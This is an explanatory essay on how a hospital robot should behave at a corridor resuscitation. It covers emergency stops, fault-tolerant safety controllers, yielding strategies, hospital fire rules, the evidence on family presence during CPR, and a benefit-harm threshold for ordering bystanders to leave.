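**A robot carrying a patient should keep hold of the patient, stop gently, then hand over to staff.** Its grip and lifting joints need brakes that engage when the power fails, so that it doesn't drop the patient. Once the robot has stopped, the patient could be stranded in a corridor away from treatment, so staff must be able to push the robot.

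The HD-1500 shows how difficult that can be. To move it by hand, a qualified person has to press the emergency stop and then hold down a brake-release button, which works only if the battery has charge. With the brakes released, the robot rolls downhill on any slope steeper than 3%. Omron forbids riding on the robot or using it around life-support systems, so no hospital should put a patient on it, but a patient carrier with the same kind of brakes would have the same problems. It would need a mechanical release that works with a flat battery and re-engages the brakes as soon as the person lets go.

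**A legged robot should step back if it can, then lower itself before the power goes off.** It stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting the power at once would make it fall, possibly onto the patient. Its emergency stop should be category 1, with a controlled crouch before the power is cut. If the robot is standing over somebody and can still balance, it should step back first. If its balance control has failed, it may fall whatever anyone does, and only distance will protect people. A legged robot should therefore stay at least its own height away from a patient on the floor unless its task requires it to be closer.

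On some of these machines, pressing the red button should start a short sequence of movements. People commonly expect it to shut everything down, so anyone who might press it needs to know beforehand that the machine will move.

### Surviving a fault

A robot can carry out these responses only if the parts that control them still work. Single-fault tolerance means that no single failure of a sensor, a wire or a piece of software can disable the robot's protection.

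Schmidt, Masannek and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance in Healthcare Robotics Using mm-Wave Radar Fusion*, apply this to an X-ray robot that hangs from the ceiling and moves around the patient. Staff normally supervise such machines by holding a grip that stops the movement when they let go, which makes a person the safeguard against collisions. If the robot is to move by itself, something else has to do that job. Their design works as follows:

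1. Two radars of different types watch nearly the same space from behind a sealed cover. A weakness in one type is less likely to affect the other.
2. One small computer, the control path, uses the radar data to decide whether the robot may carry on, must slow down because something is near, or must stop because something has entered the critical zone.
3. A second computer, the protection path, checks the radar signals, the timing and whether the first computer's decisions are plausible.
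4. If any of these checks finds a critical inconsistency, the protection path shuts the robot down through a relay with two separate channels.

In the tests, a person repeatedly walked up to the moving robot, which slowed or stopped as intended. In a separate test with a stationary cover, the radars still detected a human arm and a chair through films of disinfectant and pig blood. These results support the claim that the radars can detect people in a hospital, but they are not evidence of fault tolerance. Schmidt and colleagues ran the safety logic as ordinary software modules and have not yet built the full hardware with its separate computers.

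The design also stops the robot when a fault occurs. That is reasonable for an X-ray, which the patient can usually wait for. It would not be enough for chest compressions, which have to continue despite the fault or be taken over by someone else within seconds.

A backup controller can keep some of a robot's functions going. The main controller may be a learned system that handles crowds well but that engineers cannot fully predict. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how roboticists deal with this, as a model for systems such as chatbots. The main controller runs only while a monitor confirms that the robot is in conditions where its safety can be enforced. Outside those conditions, a simpler, more cautious controller that engineers understand well takes over.

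The corridor robot's main controller might plan a route between moving people, while its backup would only brake in a straight line and stay put. A surgical arm's backup would hold the arm in position, and a legged robot's would make it crouch.

The monitor has to switch to the backup early. Ramnauth and colleagues stress that it should account for where an action could lead, not only the next movement. At 1.2 metres per second, even a flawless backup needs 0.96 metres, so a monitor that waits until a visitor is half a metre away switches too late. A legged robot has to start crouching before it has tilted too far to recover. But a monitor that switches too readily is also a problem, because a robot that keeps stopping in a corridor becomes an obstacle.

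The backup also has to fail independently of the main controller. Omron warns that lasers cannot reliably detect glass, mirrors and other highly reflective objects. If both controllers depend on one laser, both can miss a glass door and drive the robot into it. According to the *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, the HD-1500 has a separate safety controller that triggers a controlled stop if the robot moves too fast. This protects against a fault in the speed control, but not against a collision with an object the laser has missed.

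Omron's published failure rates for two of its smaller robots cover only the safety circuits. It calculates about one dangerous failure in 29 million hours for the emergency-stop function and one in 6 million hours for the laser-triggered stop. These rates don't measure how often a working laser will fail to detect a hand, a drip line or a wheelchair's footrest.

### Getting out of the way

A robot that has stopped safely may still have to move aside, which designers call yielding.

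*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (Zhou, Hunt and Bode, 2026), a University of Bristol study, is the best direct comparison of ways to yield. In it, 56 people escaped from a virtual hotel in a first-person computer game. After a fire alarm went off and their room door opened, each participant had to get down a corridor 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide that contained four robots. Half the participants had a plain corridor, and the other half had one with niches in the walls, each 0.6 metres wide and 0.8 metres deep, just big enough for a robot.

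Each participant made the escape four times, in varying order. The robots always started from the same places, and all four behaved in the same way within a trial:

| Strategy | What the robots did | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Pulled over to the walls, or into the niches if there were any | 1.29 |
| Line escape | Moved along the edges of the corridor in the direction of the escape | 2.25 |
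| Freeze | Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Shortest path | Drove down the middle to get out quickly | 3.55 |

The differences between the ranks were statistically significant. Participants also rated hiding best on obstruction, mental effort, anxiety and politeness. They found the shortest-path robots the most obstructive and selfish. Freezing, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the industry's usual response to a crowd, came third.

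In every trial, the robot halved its speed when the participant came within 5 metres and stopped completely within 1.5 metres. A robot driving down the middle could therefore stop there and block the way, so this strategy's last place may reflect the blockage as much as the strategy itself. The result is still useful to designers because a real robot would need a similar safety stop.

When a robot hid, the closest that participants came to it averaged 1.66 metres with niches and 0.81 metres without. Participants also reported feeling calmer with niches, although this effect was small. With line escape, participants felt more delayed in the corridor with niches than in the plain corridor, but their recorded movements did not differ significantly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to use an obvious gap and resent it when it drives past. They did not measure expectations,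 and the difference in felt delay was small (r = 0.15, p = .038), so this explanation needs its own test.

The experiment has other limits. It was a game, with no motor noise and no risk of a real collision. The researchers recruited participants aged 18 to 34 at two universities, and each participant met the robots alone. Zhou and colleagues accept that line escape might do better in a dense crowd, where a row of parked robots could cause a jam. All the participants were trying to leave, while several people in the hospital corridor are trying to stay beside a patient. The participants' low opinion of freezing is probably the result that carries over best to the hospital, because a stationary robot takes up the same space whatever the emergency.

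### What hospitals tell staff and robots to do

Hospitals often rely on people to move the robot. When UNC Health Care (2018) prepared to expand its fleet of TUG delivery robots from 2 to 18, it told staff to step aside for the robots in normal use. In an emergency, staff were to press the red button and move the robot to the side, but not into a stairwell or a closet. During a fire alarm, they were to treat the robots as carts and make sure that none blocked a corridor, a doorway or an exit route.

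This is simple and works even if the robot's navigation has failed, but it needs someone with free hands who can move the robot. Omron warns that several of its robots are difficult to push even with the brakes off. In the corridor, one of the porters could do it, and would be essential until the robot was out of the way.

California expects more of the robot. OSHPD's *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), guidance from the state office that regulates hospital construction, asks hospitals to show how their robots will go to a holding room when the fire alarm sounds. The robots must leave the minimum escape width free, block no more than half of a door opening, and stop travelling if their own load is on fire. In 2026 the state still listed the guidance, unrevised, in HCAI's *Codes and Regulations*.

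The guidance also forbids robots to park in exit corridors or in corridor alcoves, the closest equivalent in a real hospital to Bristol's niches. This rule and Bristol's use of niches can be reconciled if a robot pulls into an alcove only for the seconds it takes a stretcher to pass, although a hospital would have to agree this with the fire authority. Size is a harder problem, because the carts that the guidance describes, which can weigh more than 1,000 pounds when loaded, are typically 36 inches (0.91 metres) wide and wouldn't fit into a niche 0.6 metres across. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 246-320-600* (2023) requires corridors at least 6 feet wide in areas where stretchers usually travel. In a corridor of that width, a 36-inch cart against the wall leaves 3 feet for the stretcher and whoever is pushing it.

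The Veterans Affairs manual forbids vehicles from steering around people, beds or drip stands, because that would bring the vehicles face to face with patients. They must keep to within half an inch of a marked path, and staff must keep the path clear. If there is a fire alarm, a vehicle must stop before it blocks a fire door. If it is already within 8 feet of one, it must drive through or reverse. Depending on the alarm, it then waits or moves to a position the designers chose in advance. For nursing homes in Singapore, MOHH, AIC and Hope Technik's *AMR Technical Study Part 1 (Guidelines for Infra)* (2023) says that a lift under firefighters' control must open to let a robot out, and that no robot's parking place may block a fire escape door or the firefighters' lift.

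The strongest argument for the fixed path is that people can see from the floor markings where the vehicle will go. However, the Bristol participants preferred robots that made room for them. The two approaches suit different places. The Veterans Affairs manual restricts its vehicles to areas where patients and visitors would not normally be, while a robot that answers emergencies has to go wherever the patient is. An emergency robot could combine the two approaches by choosing from a map of refuges that staff have already approved, and by stopping if it cannot reach one safely.

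Most of these rules were written for fires, when everybody should be able to get out and the robot should leave the corridor. After a cardiac arrest, the corridor has to stay open so a stretcher and more staff can come in, and the robot may be carrying something the team needs. The robot therefore has to distinguish a fire alarm from a cardiac arrest alarm.

The robot carrying the defibrillator cannot keep out of the way when it arrives, because someone has to take the device from it. It should slow down well before it reaches the group, stop at the edge of the corridor within reach of the doctor or a porter, and stay there until somebody has taken the device. Then it should back away to a refuge on the side from which no stretcher is coming. If people are standing behind it, staying against the wall is better than pushing through them. These movements don't require anyone to leave, but they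 also do nothing about the visitors crowding the doctor or the person filming.

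## Who needs to stay, and what sending people away costs

Before a robot tells anyone in the corridor to leave, somebody has to work out which people the patient can do without. Someone without a clinical task may be interpreting, comforting the patient, waiting to take over chest compressions, or unable to get out safely. Deciding whether a person should leave therefore requires judging what would happen if they left, not just checking whether they have a clinical task at the moment.

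### Who may be there

| Person | Why they may need to stay | What sending them away could cost | What they could do instead of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating staff | They are giving care or about to take over | A gap in treatment | Step back between tasks |
| Bystander giving compressions | The patient's blood flow depends on them | Compressions stop | Hand over when staff are ready |
| Relative | They support the patient and know their illnesses and wishes | Lost information, and perhaps more distress later | Stand where they can see without blocking anyone |
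| Interpreter or carer | Staff may be unable to question or reassure the patient without them | Misunderstanding, or a frightened patient | Move near the patient's head |
| Child | They cannot safely go off alone | A lost child, or the loss of the adult who goes with them | Go to a nearby room with another adult |
| Another patient who cannot move | They may depend on a drip, oxygen or help from staff | Injury, or a blocked route | Stay behind a screen |
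| Onlooker | Usually no reason | Little, unless they are really one of the others | Turn away and put the phone down |

Outside the wards, in a lobby or a car park, the person giving compressions may be a visitor. Raffay, Wittig and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation*, say that nobody should force or unduly compel a bystander to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A robot should therefore not order the visitor to continue, and it should not order them away while they are giving compressions. Once staff take over, the bystander has no clinical task but may be badly shaken. Raffay and colleagues want health systems to help bystanders find psychological support, for example by giving them contact details. That is harder if a robot sends the bystander away as soon as they stop.

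Staff standing idle may also be about to start work. In *The Impact of Withdrawn vs. Agitated Relatives during Resuscitation on Team Workload*, Sellmann, Oendorf and colleagues (2022) filmed teams of doctors resuscitating a manikin. With no relative present, the teams changed the person giving compressions a median of 1.4 times every two minutes.

A relative or regular carer might know which tablets the patient took that morning, or that a patient who cannot speak turns her head to the wall when she is in pain. Translation software could do some of an interpreter's work, but it would not have this information.

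Ordering a child to leave also sends away the adult looking after them. If that adult needs to stay, someone must first find another adult to go with the child. When the child is the patient, hospitals have long accepted that the parents belong there. Guidance on children's life support has recommended family presence for 20 years, according to *Part 3*, the American Heart Association's guideline on the ethics of resuscitation (Elmer, Atkins and colleagues, 2025).

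Another patient on a trolley may be unable to leave because they are sedated, confused or attached to equipment. Repeating the order would only add noise, so the robot should alert staff, who can move the trolley or put up a screen. A screen can also block the view of onlookers. Elmer and colleagues ask professionals to shield the patient, as far as is possible and reasonable, from people not taking part in care.

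Seven of the ten people in the corridor were non-essential at first, but that number can change within minutes. The nurse will tire, and a porter who has learned to give compressions will then take over from her. The other porter may have to fetch a stretcher. If the wheelchair user's only way out runs past that stretcher, staying put is safer, and the wheelchair user also stops counting as non-essential. Only the three visitors and the person filming would then still be non-essential.

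A robot could not tell by looking at the visitors that they do not know the patient. Raffay and colleagues count close friends and other significant people as family, so neither a surname nor a hospital record of next of kin would be enough to identify everyone who qualifies. Someone should ask whether anybody present knows the patient before sending even the visitors away.

### The case for fewer people

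Some hospitals do send people away. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) has a plan to limit numbers when its emergency department treats a badly injured child. CHOP's *Crowd Control in the Resuscitation Room* explains that crowding interferes with leadership and teamwork and can affect care. It lists how many staff fill each role. The six nurses and technicians, for example, include two nurses at the bedside, one who handles medication and one who keeps the record. One respiratory therapist attends and calls a second if necessary, and each consulting specialty may send one or two people. Only the team assigned to the case responds. A senior emergency doctor checks in and "dismisses unnecessary staff", while a security officer cordons off the hall.

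Even with these limits, the list comes to about fifteen people, so the hospital evidently wants everyone in the room to have a known job rather than to keep the number small. Several of those jobs involve no treatment. The security officer controls the crowd and never touches the patient, so a robot that kept only people with clinical tasks would send the officer away. Visiting observers and students have no job, but the plan lets them stay in the room behind a lead screen.

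The plan records what one hospital decided to do, not whether it works. Support for it comes mostly from staff opinion. In *Code Blue Emergencies*, Price, Applegarth and colleagues (2012) surveyed 49 nurses and 19 anaesthetists in the operating rooms and recovery unit of Vancouver General Hospital. "Code blue" is the hospital's call for a resuscitation team. Both groups strongly agreed that too many people came to these calls without an assigned role and that this hindered the team.

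Only about 37% of the invited staff replied, and those most bothered by crowding may have been more likely to reply. Both groups also agreed that their hospital ran these emergencies effectively, so they saw crowding as a nuisance that teams could work through. Price and colleagues found little published data on whether onlookers affect the team's performance or the patient's outcome.

Staff were less united about who should manage the crowd. Anaesthetists and recovery nurses tended to agree that a nurse should do it, while the typical operating-room nurse was neutral. Nurses also reported that they often had difficulty identifying the leader of the resuscitation, although anaesthetists thought the leader was easy to identify. A robot programmed to take instructions from the team leader would face the same difficulty and could follow the wrong person.

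The Philadelphia list and the Vancouver survey both concern hospital workers. The people whom the Vancouver staff wanted fewer of were largely colleagues who had answered the call and found nothing to do, and the patient loses almost nothing when a senior colleague sends them back to work. In the corridor, both sources are more relevant to the third and fourth doctors who come running when the alarm sounds than to the daughter, and neither supports sending her away.

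### Relatives who were offered the chance to watch

Jabre and colleagues ran the largest trial on relatives, in France. *Can I get a witness?* (Falade and Pinsky, 2014) summarises and criticises it. From November 2009 to October 2011, 15 ambulance units enrolled 570 relatives of adults who had a cardiac arrest at home, one relative for each patient. The researchers randomly assigned units, rather than individual families, to two groups. In one group, a team member systematically asked relatives whether they wished to be present during CPR. The other group followed its usual practice.

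In the group offered the chance to watch the resuscitation, 211 of 266 relatives (79%) watched, compared with 131 of 304 (43%) in the control group. Ninety days later, symptoms of post-traumatic stress were more frequent in the control group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.5). This is an increase of about 70% in the odds of having symptoms, not in the number of people who had them. The researchers found no effect on patients' survival, how the teams carried out the resuscitation or the teams' emotional stress, and no legal claims followed. One year after the event, a follow-up still found a psychological benefit for relatives who had received the offer.

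Falade and Pinsky's main criticism is that so many control relatives watched anyway. The control families also had a communication guide, which in the other group helped introduce relatives to the scene and break the news of a death. It is therefore hard to tell whether relatives benefited from being there, from the guide or from both. Having so many control relatives watch would normally shrink the difference between the groups, so it does not explain why the researchers found one. The trial is still best understood as a test of offering relatives the chance to watch, and being asked may help even those who decline.

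The trial did not test the effect of ordering out a relative who is already at the patient's side. Some control units may have ordered relatives out, but Falade and Pinsky found it unclear what usual practice involved. Such an order could do more harm than one would estimate from the trial's figures, because the relative loses something they had chosen, or less, if they are glad of a reason to go. The trial is good evidence for offering a choice but only indirect evidence about the harm of removing it.

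*The offering of family presence during resuscitation* (Oczkowski, Mazzetti and colleagues, 2015) combined the French trial with two smaller ones from emergency departments in Australia and Britain. A trained chaperone accompanied the relatives in all three. On average, relatives who received the offer scored about one point lower for both anxiety and depression, a small difference on scales that run from 0 to 21. They also had slightly fewer intrusive memories, but they avoided reminders of the event just as much. Oczkowski and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and the French trial supplied most of it.

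The finding of "no effect" on survival is uncertain. The odds ratio for death within 28 days was 1.24, with a confidence interval of 0.50 to 3.03, so the true odds of death could be half as high or three times as high when teams made the offer. About 96% of the patients in the usual-care group died within that time. With so few survivors, even a sizeable effect on survival could go unnoticed.

None of these trials took place on a hospital ward or in intensive care, which are more like the corridor than a patient's home is. *Opinions and Attitudes of Anaesthesiology and Critical Care Doctors Regarding Family Presence*, a survey of doctors in Malaysia, cites a comparison of 252 hospitals with and without a policy of allowing families to be present. The comparison found no significant difference in how often patients' hearts restarted or how many survived to go home. However, it may have missed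 an effect of family presence itself, because hospitals do not always follow their policies. Raffay and colleagues describe a noticeable gap between expert advice and daily practice, even where official policies exist.

In one trial, families of injured children could come into the trauma room with a social worker on even days and waited outside with one on odd days. Staff took the same time to get a child to a scan in both groups, so there was no sign that parents got in the way. Fewer children died when their families were inside (odds ratio 0.30), but presence alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Oczkowski and colleagues considered the trial to be at high risk of bias because families were assigned by date.

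### A study that found the opposite

In Brooklyn, relatives who had watched a resuscitation reported more symptoms of trauma than those who had not. Erogul, Likourezos and colleagues (2020), in *Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Family-witnessed Resuscitation of Emergency Department Patients*, telephoned relatives of critically ill patients about a month afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 88, the 250 who had watched averaged 30.4, and the 173 who had not averaged 25.6. Both averages were above 24, the score above which there is reason for clinical concern.

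The Brooklyn and French studies differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results:

| | French trial | Brooklyn study |
|---|---|---|
| How relatives came to watch | Chance decided which ambulance units made a systematic offer | Relatives chose for themselves |
| Support | A communication guide and a trained chaperone | Not assessed |
| Patients | Adults in cardiac arrest at home, nearly all of whom died | Critically ill adults in an emergency department, with or without CPR |
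| Time of the interview | 90 days | About 33 days |
| Who took part | 570 enrolled relatives | 423 of about 1,200 whom the interviewers reached |

Erogul and colleagues regard the lack of randomisation as their main limitation. Relatives who are closer to the patient may be more likely both to stay and to suffer afterwards, whatever they see. Immediate family made up 83% of the group that watched and 73% of the group that did not. Adjusting for this difference did not change the result, but it cannot rule out closeness as the explanation, because a patient may be closer to a niece than to a son.

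Self-selection may not be the whole explanation. Many relatives in the French trial also chose for themselves whether to watch. When the researchers compared relatives by what they had actually done, rather than by randomly assigned group, those who had not watched still had more symptoms (odds ratio 1.6). If closer relatives also tended to watch in this trial, something else must have outweighed the effect of self-selection.

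Support is a plausible explanation, because a chaperone can tell relatives what the team is doing and take them outside if it becomes too much. Erogul and colleagues ask whether social workers, chaplains or other informed guides would change the outcome. Whether the patient survived may also matter, since relatives of someone who died may be comforted to have been there, while relatives of a survivor may mainly remember the procedures. The two studies differ in too many respects for us to tell which explanation is right. Considine, Eastwood and Webster (2022) reviewed the research on adult patients and concluded that the effect of family presence varies between individuals.

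Erogul and colleagues still saw no reason to disagree with giving relatives an informed choice, and they did not conclude that hospitals should keep families out. Their result is a better argument against pressing people to stay. A robot could put that pressure on a relative by asking them to stay because they were useful, even if nobody intended it.

Neither study was designed for a family like the one in the corridor. The Brooklyn study excluded patients who did not speak English, and the French study excluded relatives the crew could not communicate with. The daughter's value as an interpreter therefore comes on top of anything these studies measured.

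### When the relative is distressed

Staff worry more about the next few minutes than about a relative's later symptoms. To test the immediate effect of a relative's presence, Sellmann and colleagues randomly assigned 366 teams, usually of three or four doctors, to work with no relative present, with a withdrawn relative or with an agitated one. Actors played the relatives. The withdrawn relative cried softly and watched, while the agitated one cried loudly and walked around the room. The analysis included 335 teams.

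| Median result, or number of teams | No relative | Withdrawn relative | Agitated relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available time spent on compressions | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Share of time spent talking with the relative | – | 11% | 23% |
| Time before starting CPR | 14 seconds | 17 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Teams with at least one unsafe shock | 30 of 113 | 31 of 105 | 54 of 117 |
| Workload score, out of 100 | 63 | 64 | 69 |

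Neither a withdrawn nor an agitated relative reduced the time spent on compressions, the main outcome. A withdrawn relative made no detectable difference to any measure of CPR quality, though the doctors reported more frustration and effort. With an agitated relative, teams started slightly later, gave breaths faster and delivered more unsafe shocks.

Sellmann and colleagues consider these effects clinically minor. That seems right for a four-second delay, but less so for unsafe shocks, which occurred in 46% of the teams with an agitated relative and 27% of those without one. The researchers counted a shock as unsafe if nobody announced it or if a team member or relative was touching the patient, so these percentages don't measure how many people were in danger. The difference does suggest that a team dealing with a distressed person has less attention left for checking that nobody is touching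 the patient.

The doctors in this simulation had to treat the patient and deal with the relative at the same time. Another person looking after the relative could have taken over much of the conversation. Sellmann and colleagues mention removing a relative only in cases of massive disruption, and even then as something the team might consider.

Noise and movement are weaker evidence of obstruction than a relative holding on to the patient during a shock, standing where the person giving compressions has to kneel, or staying in the way after a member of staff has asked them to move. The agitated actors were loud and kept walking about, so they would have triggered a detector based on noise and movement, yet the teams gave compressions for just as much of the time as without them. A robot using such a detector could also remove relatives from some communities more often than others, because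 loudness varies with how people have learned to grieve.

An order to leave could also make matters worse. If a machine tells a quiet daughter to leave, she may become agitated, and the team would then have to calm her. No study has tested this, but the 23% of time that the teams spent talking gives some idea of how much time this might take.

### What the 2025 guidelines recommend

Writing about the United States, Elmer and colleagues call allowing family presence "the recommended approach in most situations" because it can improve relatives' psychological outcomes. They say it is meant to let relatives support the patient and protect the patient's dignity, witness the team's efforts, and tell the team about the patient's condition and wishes. They also say interference by relatives is uncommon.

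Elmer and colleagues attach conditions to their recommendation. The patient's welfare has priority. Hospitals should have clear policies on whether any circumstances rule out family presence, train their staff for it, and provide strong emotional support, ideally from a team member with no other task, such as a social worker or chaplain. Elmer and colleagues based the recommendation on ethical reasoning, the published literature and expert agreement. They did not grade it or the evidence behind it, although the association usually grades both in its clinical guidelines.

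The European position is that teams should offer the family the choice to be present. Raffay and colleagues add that health systems should have clear and culturally sensitive procedures and should train their teams to support families. They should also, "as far as reasonably practicable", have a trained team member who can be assigned to support the family. Resuscitation Council UK's *Ethics guidelines* contain nearly identical recommendations.

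A hospital could follow the American wording by letting relatives stay if they ask, while the European wording requires someone to offer them the choice, as the French ambulance units did. Neither gives relatives an unconditional right to stay.

The European Resuscitation Council has also loosened its condition on support for families. Its 2021 guidelines offered families the option to be present as long as it was safe and a team member was available to support them. In the 2025 recommendations, the offer no longer depends on having that person, although health systems should try to provide one. Raffay and colleagues are stricter in their discussion of the evidence, writing that effective family presence "requires assigning a specifically trained team member". A hospital that reads only the short recommendation could conclude that support is optional, even though the trials tested family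 presence with support.

### If nobody can support the relative

A robot that arrives before the rest of the team may find a relative with no supporter. Under the 2021 European wording, its designers could have argued that the condition had not been met and that the relative should leave. That argument is much weaker under the 2025 wording, and the trials give it almost no support. Families who waited outside the children's trauma room had a social worker with them, and the French control families had a communication guide. A relative who is sent away still needs support, and one sent by a robot to wait alone would have less help than the families who stayed outside in either trial.

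The robot also could not easily take the supporter's place. Raffay and colleagues expect that person to judge whether the family can watch safely, explain what is happening, answer questions, and offer comfort without false hope. Software can explain what a defibrillator does, but comforting someone honestly requires knowing how the patient is doing, information the robot may not have, and noticing when the listener has had enough. None of these trials tested a machine in this role.

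If there is no supporter, the robot should therefore call for one and let the relative stay. It should call someone outside the resuscitation, such as a chaplain, a social worker or a nurse from another ward, because hospital robots already tend to ask for help when staff are busiest. The robot can tell the relative that somebody is coming, but only once a person has accepted the call. It should not comment on the patient's chances. It should also leave a clear way out so that relatives who want to go can do so without asking a machine.

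The robot may still have to act if the relative is in immediate danger or is physically preventing treatment. Usually the relative only needs to let go of the patient or take one step back, without leaving. If the obstruction continues, the robot should report it to the person leading the resuscitation, who can judge whether it is the kind of massive disruption that Sellmann and colleagues meant.

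In the corridor, the daughter can stand near her parent's head, clear of the nurse's arms and the defibrillator pads, where the doctor can hear her interpret. Until a trained supporter comes, the porter who is not relieving the nurse could stand beside her. He cannot explain the treatment, but he can fetch her a chair and make sure she lets go of her parent before each shock. A rule that let only people with clinical tasks stay would have sent both of them away.

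## Deciding whether to give the order

A robot will rarely be certain who is needed. The porter standing beside the daughter looks idle but may be needed, and a visitor at the edge of the group may be the patient's oldest friend. Designers need a procedure that works when the robot is unsure. The one described here is a proposal that nobody has tested on a robot.

### Five questions before an order

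The robot takes the questions in turn and stops at the first answer that rules out an order.

1. **Is there a real hazard or obstruction?** A serious breach of the patient's privacy also counts. If there is no such problem, the robot carries on with its task.
2. **Would a smaller step do?** The robot stops or moves aside if that solves the problem. Otherwise it asks for the least that would, such as "step back two metres".
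3. **Can the person leave safely?** If not, the robot alerts staff.
4. **Would care or support be lost?** If the robot has good evidence that the patient needs this person, it gives no order.
5. **Is there time to ask a human?** If so, someone in charge decides. If not, the robot weighs the likely benefit of an order against the likely harm.

A more limited order is easier to reverse. A nurse who has moved back two metres can return in a second or two, but one who has left the corridor may not hear the team call her.

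People will sometimes clear the way if they know what the problem is. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street robot with a peephole through which passers-by could read what the robot was uncertain about. People helped the robot 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the message first. One person cleared leaves from its path. These passers-by were amused and had time to spare, whereas nobody at a resuscitation will bend down to a peephole. But a hospital robot could say "I can't get past the chair", and a porter could then move the chair without anyone having to leave.

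Under the fifth question, the robot makes few decisions alone. In the corridor, the doctor is close enough to answer. If the robot itself is causing the hazard, it can usually end it by stopping, which gives it time to ask. It has to decide alone only if a danger is developing faster than anyone can reply and stopping would not remove it.

### Weighing benefit against harm

For those cases, the robot needs five quantities:

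- *q*: the probability that the person is non-essential
- *B*: the benefit if a non-essential person leaves
- *C*: the harm if a needed person leaves
- *c*: the chance that the person complies
- *D*: the cost of speaking, such as distracting the team, whether or not anyone obeys

If the person complies, there is a probability *q* of gaining *B* and a probability 1 − *q* of losing *C*. The robot should give the order only if

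*c*(*qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*) > *D*

Rearranging this gives the lowest acceptable level of confidence:

*q* > (*C* + *D*/*c*) / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that *B* = 10, *C* = 40, *c* = 0.8 and *D* = 2. Then *q* must exceed (40 + 2.5) / 50, which is 0.85. These values are invented. They assume that wrongly removing a needed person does four times as much harm as removing a non-essential person does good, and no study has measured that ratio. Changing one value at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

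| Change | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Speaking costs nothing (*D* = 0) | 0.80 |
| Half as many people comply (*c* = 0.4) | 0.90 |
| Losing a needed person is five times as harmful (*C* = 200) | 0.96 |
| Leaving is ten times as beneficial (*B* = 100) | 0.30 |

Compliance and the drawbacks of speaking have only a modest effect on the result. It depends mostly on how *B* compares with *C*, so a hospital adopting such a rule should spend most of its effort on those two values and give clinicians and families a say in them.

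The formula assumes that everybody is equally likely to comply, but an onlooker may ignore the robot while an anxious relative obeys at once. If onlookers comply half the time and needed people comply nine times in ten, the threshold rises from 0.85 to about 0.93. The robot therefore needs to be more certain before giving the order when needed people are more likely than onlookers to obey it.

*C* also has to be a net figure. A nurse who leaves a dangerous area escapes injury, and the designer should subtract that benefit from the harm to the patient. If the danger to her is greater than the harm to the patient, *C* is negative and sending her out is the better choice under the formula.

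The rule applies to one person at a time. Seven of the ten people in the corridor are non-essential at first, so for an order addressed to everybody, *q* is only 0.7 and the order fails. The robot therefore needs a way to tell people apart so that it can address them individually.

### Why the other people in the room matter

Suppose the robot has a classifier, software that sorts people into "needed" and "non-essential", and that it is right 90% of the time about each group. The chance that someone it flags as non-essential really is non-essential depends on what share of the people it sorts are non-essential, so it may not be 90%.

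With seven non-essential people out of ten, the classifier correctly flags 6.3 of them on average and wrongly flags 0.3 of the three needed people. The probability *q* that a flagged person is non-essential is 6.3 / 6.6, or about 0.95, so the order passes. With two non-essential people out of ten, the classifier correctly flags 1.8 on average and wrongly flags 0.8 of the eight needed people, so *q* falls to about 0.69 and the order fails.

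| Non-essential people out of ten | Correctly flagged, on average | Wrongly flagged, on average | *q* for a flagged person | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Passes |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 | Just passes |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.79 | Fails |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | Fails |

The situation in the corridor can move to a lower row of this table within minutes. Once both porters have jobs and the wheelchair user is safer staying where they are, only four people are non-essential. If one of the three visitors turns out to be a close friend of the patient, only three non-essential people remain, and the robot should stop giving orders even though its software is working as before. In a resuscitation room where staff have already sent away everyone without a job, a flag from the same classifier would usually be a mistake.

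An order that passes can still be wrong. If three needed people are in the corridor and the classifier has a 10% chance of error for each, it will wrongly flag at least one of them in 27% of such scenes, assuming its errors are independent. On the invented values, each wrongful order loses 34 units on average, with 32 for the expected harm (0.8 × 40) and 2 for speaking. At 0.3 wrongful orders per scene, the average loss is about 10 units per scene. The robot could avoid nearly all of this by asking the doctor "Who needs to stay?", since one question covers everybody. If the question carries the same 2-unit penalty as any other interruption, it is well worth asking.

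A less disruptive order is also easier to justify. Suppose that stepping back two metres brings most of the benefit of leaving (*B* = 8) and does little harm if the person turns out to be needed (*C* = 4). The threshold then falls to 0.54, so the robot could ask a flagged person to step back even when only two of the ten are non-essential.

### How well machines recognise people's roles

Assuming that a classifier is right 90% of the time may be optimistic. In tests on related tasks, software has been much better at recognising known individuals than at working out what people are doing.

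*Beyond Role-Based Surgical Domain Modeling* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of identifying staff in recordings of simulated operations. One method inferred each person's role from how they interacted with people and equipment. During surgery it always identified the head surgeon, but was right only 60% of the time about the anaesthetist and 48% about the circulating nurse, who fetches things for the team. The other method recognised individuals by their body shape and movement, then looked up their roles, and was right almost every time during surgery.

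That second result came from recordings of only five people. On more realistic recordings, the method recognised individuals about 86% of the time. It also needs a list of people's roles, and the patient's daughter will not be on it. Even with a perfect list, the method could identify the porter's role but could not detect that he is about to take over chest compressions.

Recognising what someone is doing is also difficult. For *EgoEMS* (2025), Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues recorded 233 simulated emergencies, mostly with professional ambulance crews, using cameras on the responders' chests. The best model correctly named the step a responder was carrying out, such as "clear for shock", 62% of the time. A robot watching from across a corridor would often have a poorer view. In some simulations, volunteers playing bystanders gave the medical history of a patient who could not speak, though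 on camera they might have looked idle.

If the classifier were 60% accurate for each group, *q* would be 0.78 in the original corridor and the order would fail. For the order to pass, the classifier would need to be about 71% accurate in that corridor, and about 96% accurate if only two of the ten people were non-essential. These comparisons are loose because identifying a role or a step is a different task from judging whether someone is needed.

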